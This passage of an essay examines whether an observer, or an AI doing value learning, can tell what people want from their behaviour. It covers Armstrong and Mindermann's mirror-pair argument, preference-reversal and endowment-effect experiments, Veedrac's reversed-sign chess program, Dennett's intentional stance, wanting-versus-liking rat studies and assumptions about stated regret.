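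The reader expected signals like this to speed things up and perhaps become the main source of evidence, but saw two complications. The child might really want the smile, and want the cupcake only as a means to it. And people who know that someone is reading their signals may start to control them, as they do when they hide their goals in a negotiation.

If the learning assumption is backwards for this child, so is every conclusion drawn from it. In the mirror pair, tears are a sign that the child got what they wanted, and the pickled onion was a treat. The observer would find no contradiction, because they used the same misread learning curve to decide what the tears meant.

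The reader also warned against inferring that someone wants a whole chain of behaviour because they take each step. A child may prefer each cupcake to stopping and still not want to have eaten nine. The reader suggested showing the person pictures of later results, such as the second, fourth, eighth and sixteenth, and watching whether they start the chain more or less often. The person must understand the pictures and have learned to trust them, so this test comes late in the process.

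Cycles of trades that leave a person with more or less money each time round make an especially good test. An observer points out the gain or loss. If the person then repeats the cycle more often, the money was perhaps the point, and if they repeat it less, they had perhaps been making a mistake. As with the learning curve, the mirror reverses both readings. A person who wants to be poor, and reliably fails at it, would also drop a losing cycle as soon as someone pointed it out.

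### Bets that people choose and bets that they price highly

Psychologists and economists have run real experiments in which what people say and what they choose come apart, and have then watched what practice does to the gap. The best known of these began with Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. They used pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. One was safe, with a high chance of a modest win, and the other was a long shot, with a small chance of a large win. A typical pair, from later work, is:

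- Safe bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and 1 in 36 of losing $1. The average payoff is $3.86.
- Long shot: 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and 25 in 36 of losing $1.50. The average payoff is $3.85.

Students first chose between the two bets in each pair, a safe bet and a long shot. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet over it. This is a preference reversal, since their choices favored the safe bet and their prices favored the long shot.

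The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had produced the result. They wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They paid some subjects according to their answers and used a selling procedure that rewards honest prices. The subject names a minimum price, a random device makes an offer, and the subject sells at the offered price if it is at least the minimum. Naming a false minimum can't help the subject, who might miss a sale they want or have to make one they don't.

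The reversals persisted when students played for real money. Those students put a higher price on the long shot in 70% of the cases where they chose the safe bet, compared with 56% among students playing for imaginary money. Choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet was much rarer, at 13% of long-shot choices with real money and 11% with imaginary money, so random slips don't explain the pattern.

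We can apply the four traits from the gift example here by treating a price as a statement about which bet the person wants. The trait c is +1 if they choose the bet they want, and i·e is +1 if their prices favour that bet. In a reversal, the choice and the prices disagree, so one of c and i·e is +1 and the other is −1. If the person has a settled want at all, a reversal is therefore good evidence that either their choice or their prices are wrong, but it doesn't show which.

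Practice can make people's choices and the prices they state more consistent. Collins and James (2015) report that preference reversals persisted despite the changes Grether and Plott made, but that a later experiment reduced them. In that experiment, described in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people price the bets in auctions, with feedback, and repeat the task. By the fifth round, reversals were less common, and the remaining ones occurred about equally often in each direction.

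A harsher form of practice resembles the loop that Armstrong's reader had in mind. Suppose a person prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but prefers the safe bet. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for $6, let them swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4. The person again holds neither bet, but has lost $2. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put people through such trades in 1990, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds.

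When choice and price agree after practice, c and i·e have the same sign. They could both be +1, if the person has learned to choose and price correctly, or both −1, if the person has learned to get both wrong. Before practice, when choice and price disagreed, an observer knew that exactly one was wrong. Afterwards the observer knows only that both are right or both are wrong. People naturally assume that both are right, and surely they are correct, but the agreement doesn't establish it.

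It is also unclear what people learn in these auctions. If each round ends with an announcement of the market price, their next bids may drift towards that price and reflect other people's bids more than their own wishes. Without a market to correct it, the gap between people's choices and valuations tends to persist. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) asked whether randomness in people's preferences could explain these reversals. They found that people were quite regular in both their choices and their valuations, but that the two kinds of task seemed to prompt different ways of thinking.

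### Discovered preferences

Plott later suggested why practice might remove such anomalies. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, from *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), people have consistent preferences but have to find out what they are. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive. With practice, feedback and something at stake, they come to choose in line with those preferences.

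This is the learning assumption in an economist's terms. Unlike the bare assumption, it predicts that experienced people will be more consistent than beginners. John List tested this at a sports-card show. He gave each participant one of two pieces of memorabilia of similar value, picked at random, then offered to swap it for the other.

If owning an item makes no difference to how much people like it, about half of them should swap, whichever item is more popular. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first item. Half of them (35% of everyone) receive the second and swap it. Half of the other 30% (15% of everyone) receive the first and swap it, so 50% swap in total. In results List published in 2003, only 23% of ordinary visitors swapped, compared with 45% of professional dealers. Economists call the visitors' reluctance to part with what they had just been given the endowment effect. Experience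 seemed to matter among the visitors too, since 47% of those who traded at least six times a month swapped, compared with 7% of the rest.

Dealers may have been people who never grew attached to things. To address this, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people market experience himself and found that experience alone can remove the endowment effect. PsyPost describes a later experiment in which he, Ali Hortaçsu, Howard Nusbaum and others paid inexperienced people to trade on eBay for two months. The endowment effect shrank, and so did the brain activity that the researchers associated with the pain of selling.

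Even when practice really improves people's choices, it may not teach them anything about what they want. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish choice uncertainty from trade uncertainty. A person with choice uncertainty doesn't know which item they would rather have. A person with trade uncertainty doesn't know what trading involves and may fear a bad deal. The researchers made some participants trade in practice rounds, and those participants no longer held on to the items they were given. The participants had learned that trading was harmless, which they could have learned without finding out which item they preferred.

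The benchmark of one half also can't distinguish rational visitors from anti-rational ones, who make sure to go home with the item they like less. If every visitor at a show were anti-rational, the half who received that item at the start would keep it, and the half who received the item they prefer would swap it away. The swapping rate would be 50%, the same as for perfectly rational visitors. List's experiment can detect people who cling to what they have, but it couldn't detect people who always choose the item they like less, and he had no reason to look for them.

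### Consistent prices from an arbitrary start

According to the discovered preference hypothesis, consistency after practice is a sign that a person has found a preference they already had. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, show that people can be consistent without such a prior preference.

Their first experiment took place in a marketing class at MIT. According to Ariely in HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*, 55 students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products. They then stated the most they would pay for each. The products included wine, chocolates, a book and computer equipment, and were worth between $10 and $100, according to *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same three researchers. The purchases were real,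 so a silly answer could cost a student money.

The table gives the average price offered by the fifth of the class with the lowest digits and by the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high digits offered about three times as much. But nearly all the students, whatever their digits, would pay more for the keyboard than for the trackball and more for the rare wine than for the ordinary one. The order of the prices made sense even though their level came from a number with no bearing on the goods. (Why people count this as a bias and not as an unusual taste is a separate matter.)

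An experimenter who met only one of these students could easily be misled. The student would give sensible, consistent answers, and further questions would probably get more of the same. Ariely and his co-authors call this an "illusion of order". The experimenter would have to compare people with different digits to see that the level of the answers is arbitrary.

Students who didn't know what a trackball was worth might have taken the number as a hint, so Ariely and colleagues also had people put a price on listening to unpleasant sounds through headphones. The listeners heard a sample first, so they knew what they were selling, and nobody could resell the experience. The researchers first asked whether they would listen again for 10 or 50 cents. Those asked about 50 cents went on to demand about 60 cents on average, and those asked about 10 cents demanded about 40. Both groups asked for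 more when the sound lasted longer. The researchers report that the effect of the first number doesn't shrink as people gain experience with a good, and that market forces don't necessarily reduce it.

That is a problem for the discovered preference hypothesis, but the size of the effect is in dispute. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the sounds and in 2014 reported a much weaker effect. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found that anchors had a moderate effect on valuations overall. Experience may also matter. In sports-card markets, anchors have changed what some ordinary visitors would pay in unfamiliar situations, with no sign of the same effect on experienced traders. It is probably true that arbitrary numbers can move people's prices, though by less than the MIT figures, and that practice reduces the effect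 in some markets.

None of these experiments tests whether people want the opposite of what they say and choose. A student whose wants were reversed, and who always spoke and chose against them, would name the same prices. The experiments do show that consistent answers are weaker evidence of a settled want than they seem. The tea drinker with the perfect record might have taken whichever cup was nearer on the first morning, then made every later choice match it.

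In one case, the first question even seemed to determine whether people thought something was worth having or worth avoiding. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* describes an experiment in which researchers asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear their professor recite poetry, and others whether they would attend if he paid them $2. All the students then learned that the recital would be free. Among those asked about paying, 35% wanted to attend, compared with 8% of those asked about being paid.

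Many of these students probably had no settled view on hearing their professor read poetry, and took the question as a clue to whether it would be enjoyable or a chore. Neither group was acting against its wishes the way an anti-rational planner would. Armstrong's reader would presumably want to hold fifty recitals and see who kept coming back. That might show which students had come to like the recitals, assuming people return to things they like.

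## A chess program that minimises on hardware with reversed signs

Choices, statements and learning curves all show the tea drinker from the outside. An experimenter who could follow every signal inside the person's head might find the wish for tea there. In 2019 Veedrac, a user of the online forum LessWrong, described a computer whose goal could not be identified even by following every signal. Veedrac gave the description in a comment on Armstrong's post *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, warning that it was sketchy and that Veedrac might not stand by it after more thought.

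### Three moves and two manuals

A chess program scores each position it might reach and chooses its move by minimax. For each of its own moves, it finds the opponent's most damaging reply, then plays the move that leaves it with the best score. Veedrac's program stores the scores as floating-point numbers, which use one digit, the sign bit, to mark plus or minus. Usually 0 means plus and 1 means minus.

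Suppose the program has three possible moves, and minimax has already reduced the replies to each move to a single score. The table uses a shortened code of four binary digits, a sign bit followed by three digits for the size, so 3 is 0 011 and −5 is 1 101.

A second program reverses the sign of every score and plays the move with the lowest score. On an ordinary machine, its sign bits would all be the opposite of the first program's, so an engineer could tell the two apart. But Veedrac runs it on a machine where 1 means plus and 0 means minus, the reverse of the usual convention.

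| Move | Score in the first program | Signal, ordinary machine | Score in the second program | Signal, reversed machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bishop | 3 | 0 011 | −3 | 0 011 |
| Castle | 1 | 0 001 | −1 | 0 001 |
| Leave a rook undefended | −5 | 1 101 | 5 | 1 101 |

The first program plays the largest number, 3, and the second plays the smallest, −3, so both take the bishop. They also send the same signals along the same wires. On the ordinary machine, the circuit that picks out the larger of two numbers has to put 0 011 ahead of 0 001, and 0 001 ahead of 1 101. On the reversed machine, the circuit that picks out the smaller number has to put them in the same order, so it can be the same circuit. Only the manuals differ, since one calls the circuit "larger" and the other calls it "smaller". (Adding scores works equally well on both machines. Multiplying them doesn't, because the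 product of two negative numbers is positive, but minimax only has to compare.)

Ordinary computers have a milder version of this problem. A contributor to the chess-programming discussion *Evaluation using unsigned integers question* (2021) pointed out that the same hardware does both signed and unsigned arithmetic, and that minimax needs a way to tell which of two scores is larger. In the most common format for whole numbers, the digits 1101 stand for −3 if the programmer treats them as signed and for 13 otherwise. An engineer could therefore learn from the wires that the machine ranks taking the bishop first and leaving the rook undefended last, but not whether the first move in the ranking is the best or the worst.

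Veedrac asked how the difference between rational and anti-rational could exist in the program itself if the same wires are both. To Veedrac, the difference seemed to exist only in people's models of the program, which would explain why Armstrong struggled to detect it. That answer is enough for someone who only wants to predict the machine's moves. But someone who offers to take over the game on the program's behalf still doesn't know what to aim for, because under the first manual they should try to win and under the second they should try to lose.

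### A mountain and its height map

Veedrac concluded only that reward functions are a poor way to represent people's preferences, not that people have none. Veedrac accepted the theorem that a mirror pair can be described about as briefly as the original. But two equally short descriptions may describe physical things that are not equally simple. Veedrac argued that nobody had shown that a physical person who competently seeks a good outcome is as simple as one who seeks a bad outcome and reliably misses it.

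Veedrac compared this with a mountain and its height map, which is a grid of numbers. A program that finds the way down by always moving to the lowest number nearby might step from 300 to 200 to 100. If someone puts a minus sign in front of every number, a program that always moves to the highest number nearby takes the same route, from −300 to −200 to −100, and the two programs are about the same length. A boulder rolls down the real mountain without any program. To reverse this, someone would have to turn the mountain inside out to make a pit, then build a machine that could sense the slope and climb it. Veedrac wouldn't have been very surprised to find a similar asymmetry between good and bad feelings.

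The comparison helps only if the two people are physically different. The boulder can fail to climb without having any mechanism for trying, so describing it as longing for the summit but being hopeless at climbing adds nothing to our account of it.

"The reversed tea drinker" could likewise mean either of two people. The relabelled drinker has the same brain as the ordinary tea drinker and takes the same pleasure in each cup. Only the description has changed. The miserable drinker is physically different, because each cup makes them unhappy and something in their brain steers them towards it anyway. The mathematics of the mirror pair applies to the relabelled drinker, who needs no extra machinery. Veedrac's mountain is about the miserable drinker, who might well need some.

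Veedrac was tempted to go further and claim that people avoid misery because it is bad, rather than the reverse. On this view, good and bad feelings differ in themselves, even though anyone can reverse the signs in a model. A computer that understood what unhappiness is like would then not need to assume what people prefer.

In a later comment, Veedrac compared preferences with temperature. The maker of a thermometer can use higher numbers for hotter or for colder, and neither choice is simpler. A program told to raise the reading might therefore freeze the room. Some rooms are still warmer than others, and Veedrac thought that some outcomes are likewise better for a person than others, however anyone numbers them.

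Armstrong replied that saying what an agent prefers is always an interpretation. He said he didn't follow Veedrac's point, and he explained his own in more detail in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, which starts from an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### Desires that a system ought to have

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its materials, which is the only way to predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and expect the clock to ring at the right time because somebody designed it to. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to desire, and we predict that it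 will act on those beliefs to get what it desires.

The tea drinker can see the tray, so they ought to know which pot holds the tea. They ought to want what is on Dennett's basic list: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. A hot drink gives comfort, but the list doesn't mention tea. Dennett relies on speech for desires that specific, and he counts what a person says freely as the best evidence of them. The tea drinker has said they want tea, so they will take it.

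Dennett's approach excludes an anti-rational reading from the start, because it assumes perfect rationality and revises that assumption downwards only as circumstances require. He also asks for a special story before he will attribute a bizarre or harmful desire to anyone. This is close to what philosophers call the principle of charity.

Dennett thinks some interpretations are better than others. An observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, he writes, but how well it works is a matter of objective fact. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. They predict exactly how a broker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they don't realise that countless other movements, by any number of people, would have placed the same order. The Martians have missed a real pattern, which people describe by talking about beliefs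 and desires.

This also lets Dennett dismiss silly cases. One could treat a lectern as a fully rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But everybody already knew that the lectern would stay there, and Dennett made up the belief and the desire to fit. The same complaint applies to the fully rational degenerate pair, which predicts well only because it already contains the person's behaviour.

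The mirror of the intended pair is harder for Dennett to dismiss, because it makes all the same predictions and arguably describes the same pattern. In a note, he borrows an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded text is, the less likely it is that two systematically unrelated decipherings will both make sense of it. Years of watching the tea drinker should therefore rule out most rival accounts. But the mirror is just the intended pair with "wants" changed to "wants to avoid" and "succeeds" changed to "fails", so it will fit her behaviour as well as the intended pair does, however long we watch.

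Dennett allows that two rival interpretations of a person may be about equally good, and he thinks there is then no fact about which set of beliefs and desires is the real one. He considers this possibility negligible in practice for human beings. He is right as far as prediction is concerned, since either interpretation is good enough for that purpose.

### A stance for helping people

Taking Armstrong's preference stance also means treating something as having preferences, but without assuming that it pursues them rationally. The aim is to satisfy those preferences rather than to predict behaviour, so it matters whether an observer picks an account or its mirror, in which the preferences are reversed.

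Armstrong also had to explain why guessing what people want usually helps predict what they do. He argues that evolution gave people an "empathy machine", which models other things as if they were human. People applied it to the weather and came up with gods, but it works much better on other people. Armstrong suspects that people's goals and their expectations about how others act on goals evolved together, because using the same machinery for both was easier than building each separately.

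An observer without this machinery would find the results complicated. "Thor is angry" comes naturally to a person who hears thunder, but a full definition of Thor and anger would be much longer than the laws of electromagnetism. Armstrong thinks the same is true of the ordinary reading of the tea drinker.

Armstrong's example in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* is clickbait, which he defines roughly as something that a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Clicks show only what people are likely to click on, so programmers who want a filter have to label examples by their own judgement. They mostly agree with one another and with the users because they all interpret people in much the same way. Armstrong doesn't object to this method, but he wants programmers to know that they are adding assumptions, because their labels may fail in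 new situations or where users see things differently.

He concluded that "agent A has preferences R" is not a fact about the world. He wrote that an AI that predicted everybody's behaviour perfectly could still decide that people are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong."

Veedrac objected that "I prefer a happy life to one of pure agony" seemed a plain fact, and that anyone who denied it would be mistaken. Armstrong answered that people do have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can work out through empathy and self-reflection, and that this was enough for him. But he said a generic outside observer wouldn't find any specific set of preferences in us, so somebody would have to put human empathy into an AI first. Veedrac then asked whether this would still be true of an outside observer that had superhuman intelligence and fully understood how feelings arise and what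 they are like.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't answer this question, because it is about observers who know only a person's behaviour and favour short descriptions. An observer who also knew everything about the person's brain and feelings might be better able to tell what the person wants, so Armstrong's conclusion goes further than the proof.

### Labels on a wiring diagram

In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent's internals. Black-box knowledge covers only the agent's policy. White-box knowledge also covers its algorithm, including which parts it has and which part feeds into which. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels for the parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

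Armstrong thinks simplicity works very well for inferring an algorithm from behaviour, but not for inferring how to label the algorithm's parts. In his diagram, someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", or label a part "tuna", without moving any arrows.

To choose sensible labels, an observer has to add what Armstrong calls structural assumptions. One is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. This might help an observer find where the tea drinker's brain stores an attitude to tea, but it wouldn't show whether the attitude is liking or loathing, because a settled loathing changes slowly too. Another of his examples, that red faces and shouting mean anger, does indicate whether an attitude is positive or negative, but only because the observer has already assumed what those signs mean.

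Mindermann and Armstrong had met the same difficulty in an appendix to their paper, where they wrote two programs for Alice, the poker player who may want either Bob's money or Bob himself. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone reading the code could tell which Alice it described, provided that the variable named for her chance of winning really stands for that. If the variable stood for her chance of losing, the first program would make her call when she expected to lose.

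One reader of the 2020 post doubted that preferences have to be part of the agent, and suggested that onlookers might calculate them from many parts that mean nothing individually. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. Another reader thought an AI would find the idea of preferences useful for the same reasons people do. When two hockey teams change ends for the second period, only the aim has to change in a description that keeps each team's aim separate from its skill. This is a fair reason to expect an AI to separate the two, but it doesn't show which goal the players want to hit. A description in which players always shoot at the goal they least want to hit would need the same single change.

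### Rats that climb towards a shock

Neuroscientists have sometimes had to relabel signals in real brains. In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces the pleasure of a reward. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall that they believed this too, until experiments on rats changed their minds. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two reward-related regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still showed all the normal signs of enjoying a sweet solution when experimenters put it into their mouths. Robinson and Berridge now distinguish "wanting", the pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it, and they connect dopamine only with wanting.

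Researchers judge enjoyment by facial expressions. Babies, apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces, such as licking their lips at sweet tastes and gaping at bitter ones, and Robinson and Berridge compare their method to the way parents tell whether a baby enjoys its food. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes how researchers use these expressions to find "hedonic hotspots", small regions of the brain where stimulation increases the reactions to sweetness. The label depends on how researchers interpret the faces, so someone who took licking for disgust and gaping for delight would find the same regions but call them centres of displeasure.

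The brain-imaging study *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* links activity in one region to wanting a reward and activity in another, after juice arrives, to liking it. The researchers call this interpretation inferential because they didn't ask participants how much they enjoyed the juice. Even if they had asked, they would have had to take the answers at face value, as the tea drinker's friends do.

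Wanting and liking usually go together, but Nguyen and Berridge (2025) separated them in *Wanting what hurts*. They made neurons in rats' central amygdala, a region involved in responses to both rewards and threats, sensitive to laser light. They then switched on a laser whenever a rat came within 2 centimetres of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. In one group the light could activate every type of neuron in the region. Over three days these rats touched the rod often enough to get about 14 shocks a day, while control rats got fewer than 2. They also climbed over a barrier about 12 times in 20 minutes to reach the rod and get a shock. On the fourth day the researchers left the laser off, and the number of shocks fell to roughly a fifth of its earlier level. It rose again when they turned the laser back on.

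These rats are the closest laboratory case to the miserable drinker, though there are other ways to read the result. Perhaps they wanted the laser and put up with the shocks. *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus* reports that rats licked an empty bottle to get stimulation of the same region. But about 40% of Nguyen and Berridge's rats wouldn't work for the laser alone, and these rats were almost as strongly attracted to the rod as the others. Or the laser may have made the shocks less unpleasant. On the first day, control rats spent about 129 seconds defensively kicking bedding at the rod, while the stimulated rats spent about 13.

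If Nguyen and Berridge are right, one process in the rat's brain (wanting) drives it towards the rod while another (liking) registers that the rod hurts. A complete wiring diagram would show both, but someone would still have to decide which of them represents the rat's reward function. If it is wanting, the rat is competent and a helper should let it at the rod, but if it is liking, the rat is planning badly and a helper should take the rod away. Most people would surely take the rod away, but their reason would be a view about what matters to a rat, not the diagram.

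Activity in these neurons also has no fixed meaning. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) paired amygdala stimulation with sugar for some rats, cocaine for others and a shock rod for others. Each group pursued whatever had been paired with the stimulation. But when the researchers paired the stimulation with a stimulus in a fear-learning test, the rats became more defensive. A researcher who labelled these neurons "good" after the sugar experiment would have predicted the opposite result in the fear experiment.

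What people say can also conflict with what they do. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An experimenter could tell from this mismatch that something was wrong, but the tea drinker's words and choices match, so they give no such clue.

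### Why feelings and actions line up

Veedrac recognised that appealing to the badness of misery doesn't explain why a species couldn't evolve to seek out whatever feels worst. Feelings and actions can hardly have lined up by coincidence, so there must be a reason, but Veedrac didn't know what it was.

Natural selection alone doesn't explain why people want what they choose, because a person who drank the right things would survive even if drinking made them miserable. Dennett writes that evolution designed people to want what they ought to want, but he concedes that this explains very little about how the machinery works.

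The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has a theory that explains more. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, genes specify certain rewards as goals, and a single specification produces both the drive to get a reward and the emotion that follows getting it, so evolution doesn't have to specify the goals twice. If Rolls is right, a person whose brain makes them enjoy coffee and seek tea would need extra machinery to turn one into the other, much as Veedrac suspected. But the theory explains only why the drive and the emotion go together, not why the emotion is pleasant. A species whose genes linked seeking food to feeling miserable when eating it would also need only one specification, and would eat just as well.

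To exclude that species, Veedrac would have to say more about what misery is. If misery by its nature pushes a creature away from whatever causes it, evolution could not have made misery attract creatures to its causes instead. But then part of what makes misery bad is that creatures avoid it, which Veedrac wanted to deny. If its badness is a further quality, independent of anything misery makes a creature do, that quality could settle what the tea drinker really prefers. But then the match between feeling and action is unexplained again, and it is hard to see how measuring neural activity could reveal the quality.

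People seem to get round this in their own case. Someone who enjoys a cup of tea can tell that the feeling isn't misery without watching their own behaviour. If they also assume that similar brains have similar feelings, they could compare a scan of their own brain with a scan of another tea drinker's and rule out, with some confidence, that the other person is miserable. A computer could make the same comparison, but it would need at least one scan reliably labelled by someone who can tell pleasure from misery and reports it truthfully.

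Even that wouldn't rule out the relabelled drinker, who enjoys tea as much as anyone but, on the reversed account, doesn't want to enjoy it. To rule them out, we must also assume that people want what they enjoy. This is usually true, but it isn't true by definition if Robinson and Berridge are right that wanting and liking are separate processes.

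## A person who regrets a choice, and what must be assumed to believe them

A man watching television says that if he were more rational, he would be exercising instead. He claims to want one thing while doing another, so he is describing his competence as well as his wants, whereas someone who says "I prefer tea" describes only a want. If a listener could rely on the man's statement, it would help a great deal in choosing between compatible pairs.

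A reader of Kokotajlo's post used remarks like this one to object to Mindermann and Armstrong. The reader accepted their theorem but thought it was the wrong one to prove, because it requires only that a planner and reward function fit the person's policy. In the reader's view, the pair should also fit everything else we have observed, including people saying that they ought to be exercising, or that their reward function really isn't empty. The reader thought such remarks carry information about how behaviour splits into wants and competence, and that no degenerate pair could fit them. If so, Occam's razor would be good enough for inferring what people want, at least in familiar situations.

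The reader conceded that the theorem would still apply to a mind picked at random from all possible minds, but argued that an observer who met an alien from our own universe could consider how its species probably evolved and what it seemed to say about its values. Physicists have no such help, since they never receive a statement that the laws of nature are empty and that all the complexity lies in the initial conditions. Kokotajlo agreed that this was an important difference between inferring preferences and doing science.

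Suppose the man's remark is true. The table shows what he would do under each account if he became fully rational and kept the same reward function.

| Account of the man | If he were rational, he would | His remark is |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to exercise, gives in to the sofa (intended pair) | exercise | true |
| Wants exactly what he does | watch television | false |
| Has no preferences | do nothing in particular | false |
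| Wants the opposite of whatever he does | do anything but watch television | arguably true |
| Wants the sofa, usually defeats the wish (mirror of the intended pair) | watch television | false |

One true remark would rule out three of the four wrong accounts, including the mirror, which no number of trials could rule out. A second true remark, such as "I went for a run yesterday because I wanted to", would rule out the fourth. This fits Armstrong's estimate that two bits of information would remove the degenerate pairs.

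Armstrong replied that a remark is a speech act, and asked how anyone knows the speaker is telling the truth. If the man wants to do exactly what he does, he wants to watch television and to say that sentence, whether or not it is true. This account predicts the sentence with certainty, so hearing it is no evidence against the account. Armstrong thought brain data had the same problem, and that connecting evidence to preferences always requires some assumption.

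His reply shows that remarks alone don't exclude these accounts, but remarks might still help indirectly. People talk about wants and mistakes in an orderly way, and the shortest program that generates all this talk may contain something like wants and mistakes. That would favour Kokotajlo's hypothesis and count against the degenerate pairs, though not against the mirror.

### A sword or an iPhone

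In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong proposes "stated regret is accurate" as the assumption needed to infer what a person wants from the regret they express. He treats such an assumption as part of the definition of a person's reward function, rather than as a way to discover one that already existed.

In a calculation, the assumption works as an extra update. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a person did or didn't want the thing they now say they regret losing. The person would express regret in either case, so hearing it leaves the odds even. If the observer assumes that stated regret is accurate 95% of the time, the odds become 19 to 1 that the person wanted it. Building the assumption into the starting probabilities would give the same answer, but sometimes only one of the two calculations is feasible.

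In Armstrong's example, chance gives a person either a sword or an iPhone. After a sword they say they are happy with the gift, and after an iPhone they say they are unhappy with it. Their reward function has four constants, any of which can be negative:

- α is how much they prefer getting the sword to getting the iPhone.
- β is how much they prefer saying "happy" to saying "unhappy", whatever the gift.
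- γ is an addition to β that applies after a sword.
- δ is an addition to β that applies after an iPhone.

A rational person says "happy" after a sword only if β + γ ≥ 0, and "unhappy" after an iPhone only if β + δ ≤ 0. Together these give γ ≥ −β ≥ δ. For an anti-rational person, both inequalities are reversed. α appears in neither condition because the person did not choose the gift. That leaves four possibilities.

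| | Rational planner | Anti-rational planner |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the sword (α > 0) | tells the truth | tries to lie and fails |
| Prefers the iPhone (α < 0) | lies successfully | tries to tell the truth and fails |

These four cases correspond to the honest drinker, the leaky liar, the trapped liar and the bungler, with presents instead of drinks. Assuming that stated regret is accurate rules out the bottom row, so a friend knows to buy swords. As Armstrong points out, the anti-rational planner is still possible, because the assumption is about what the person wants and not how well they pursue it.

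He then lets the person act to raise or lower their chance of getting the sword. Someone who tries to get it and then says they are happy with it looks rational, and someone who tries to avoid it and then says the same looks anti-rational. Suppose people err as often as in the tea trials, so a rational person pursues what they want with probability 0.881 and an anti-rational person with probability 0.119. Each time the person pursues what they say they want, the odds that they are rational rise by a factor of about 7.4. Ten such trials raise the odds by a factor of almost 500 million. Without the assumption about regret, the same ten trials do not change the odds between a rational sword lover and an anti-rational sword hater.

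Once we have determined what a person wants by some other means, repeated experiments can establish that they are competent at getting it. The results would still fit a few odder planners (ways of turning wants into choices), such as one that is rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about discussing them, but a simplicity prior makes these less likely.

### When regret is misleading

Armstrong asked whether stated regret gives a good definition of what people want, and answered "kinda". It depends on whether the person is speaking privately or to a beloved but formal relative who has just handed them the present. They may even be talking about a different gift. The man on the sofa might have made his remark because his sister, a keen runner, had just walked in. One reader imagined a "hyperregret disorder", in which a person regrets every choice they make. We could learn nothing about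 their preferences from their regret, since they would have expressed it whatever they had chosen.

Exceptions like these weaken the argument from simplicity. "Stated regret is accurate" is a short rule, but "stated regret is accurate except in front of relatives, gift-givers and keen runners" is longer, and the full list of exceptions would be much longer. Without that list, the observer must again separate complicated biases from real wants. Armstrong thought that "stated regret is often accurate" would still help somewhat.

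He suggested asking people whether regret expressed in a given situation is likely to be genuine, which would require assuming that their answers are correct. Another possibility was to look for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. He also wanted other assumptions to balance this one, so that nobody would build a machine that merely minimised regret, which might keep the man from ever hearing that exercise is good for him.

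Another reader noticed that Armstrong seemed to assume moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think, but thought the post would work equally well for a realist. For a realist, an assumption about what people really want could be true or false, but according to Armstrong's argument, nobody could test it by observing behaviour.

### Asking more people

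A follow-up post, also called *Normative assumptions*, questions relying only on regret when people make so many other statements about what they value. The difficulty is that people lie and are biased. To address this, a programmer might label a collection of lies and half-truths and train a program to discount similar statements.

Armstrong objected that the labels are only more human testimony. If someone says "I am not racist" and then "I am telling the truth in the previous statement", the second sentence is no safer than the first. If other people do the labelling, the program uses their opinions and biases to assess the speaker's. (His later proposal to train a lie detector on checkable facts escapes this objection but needs an assumption of its own.)

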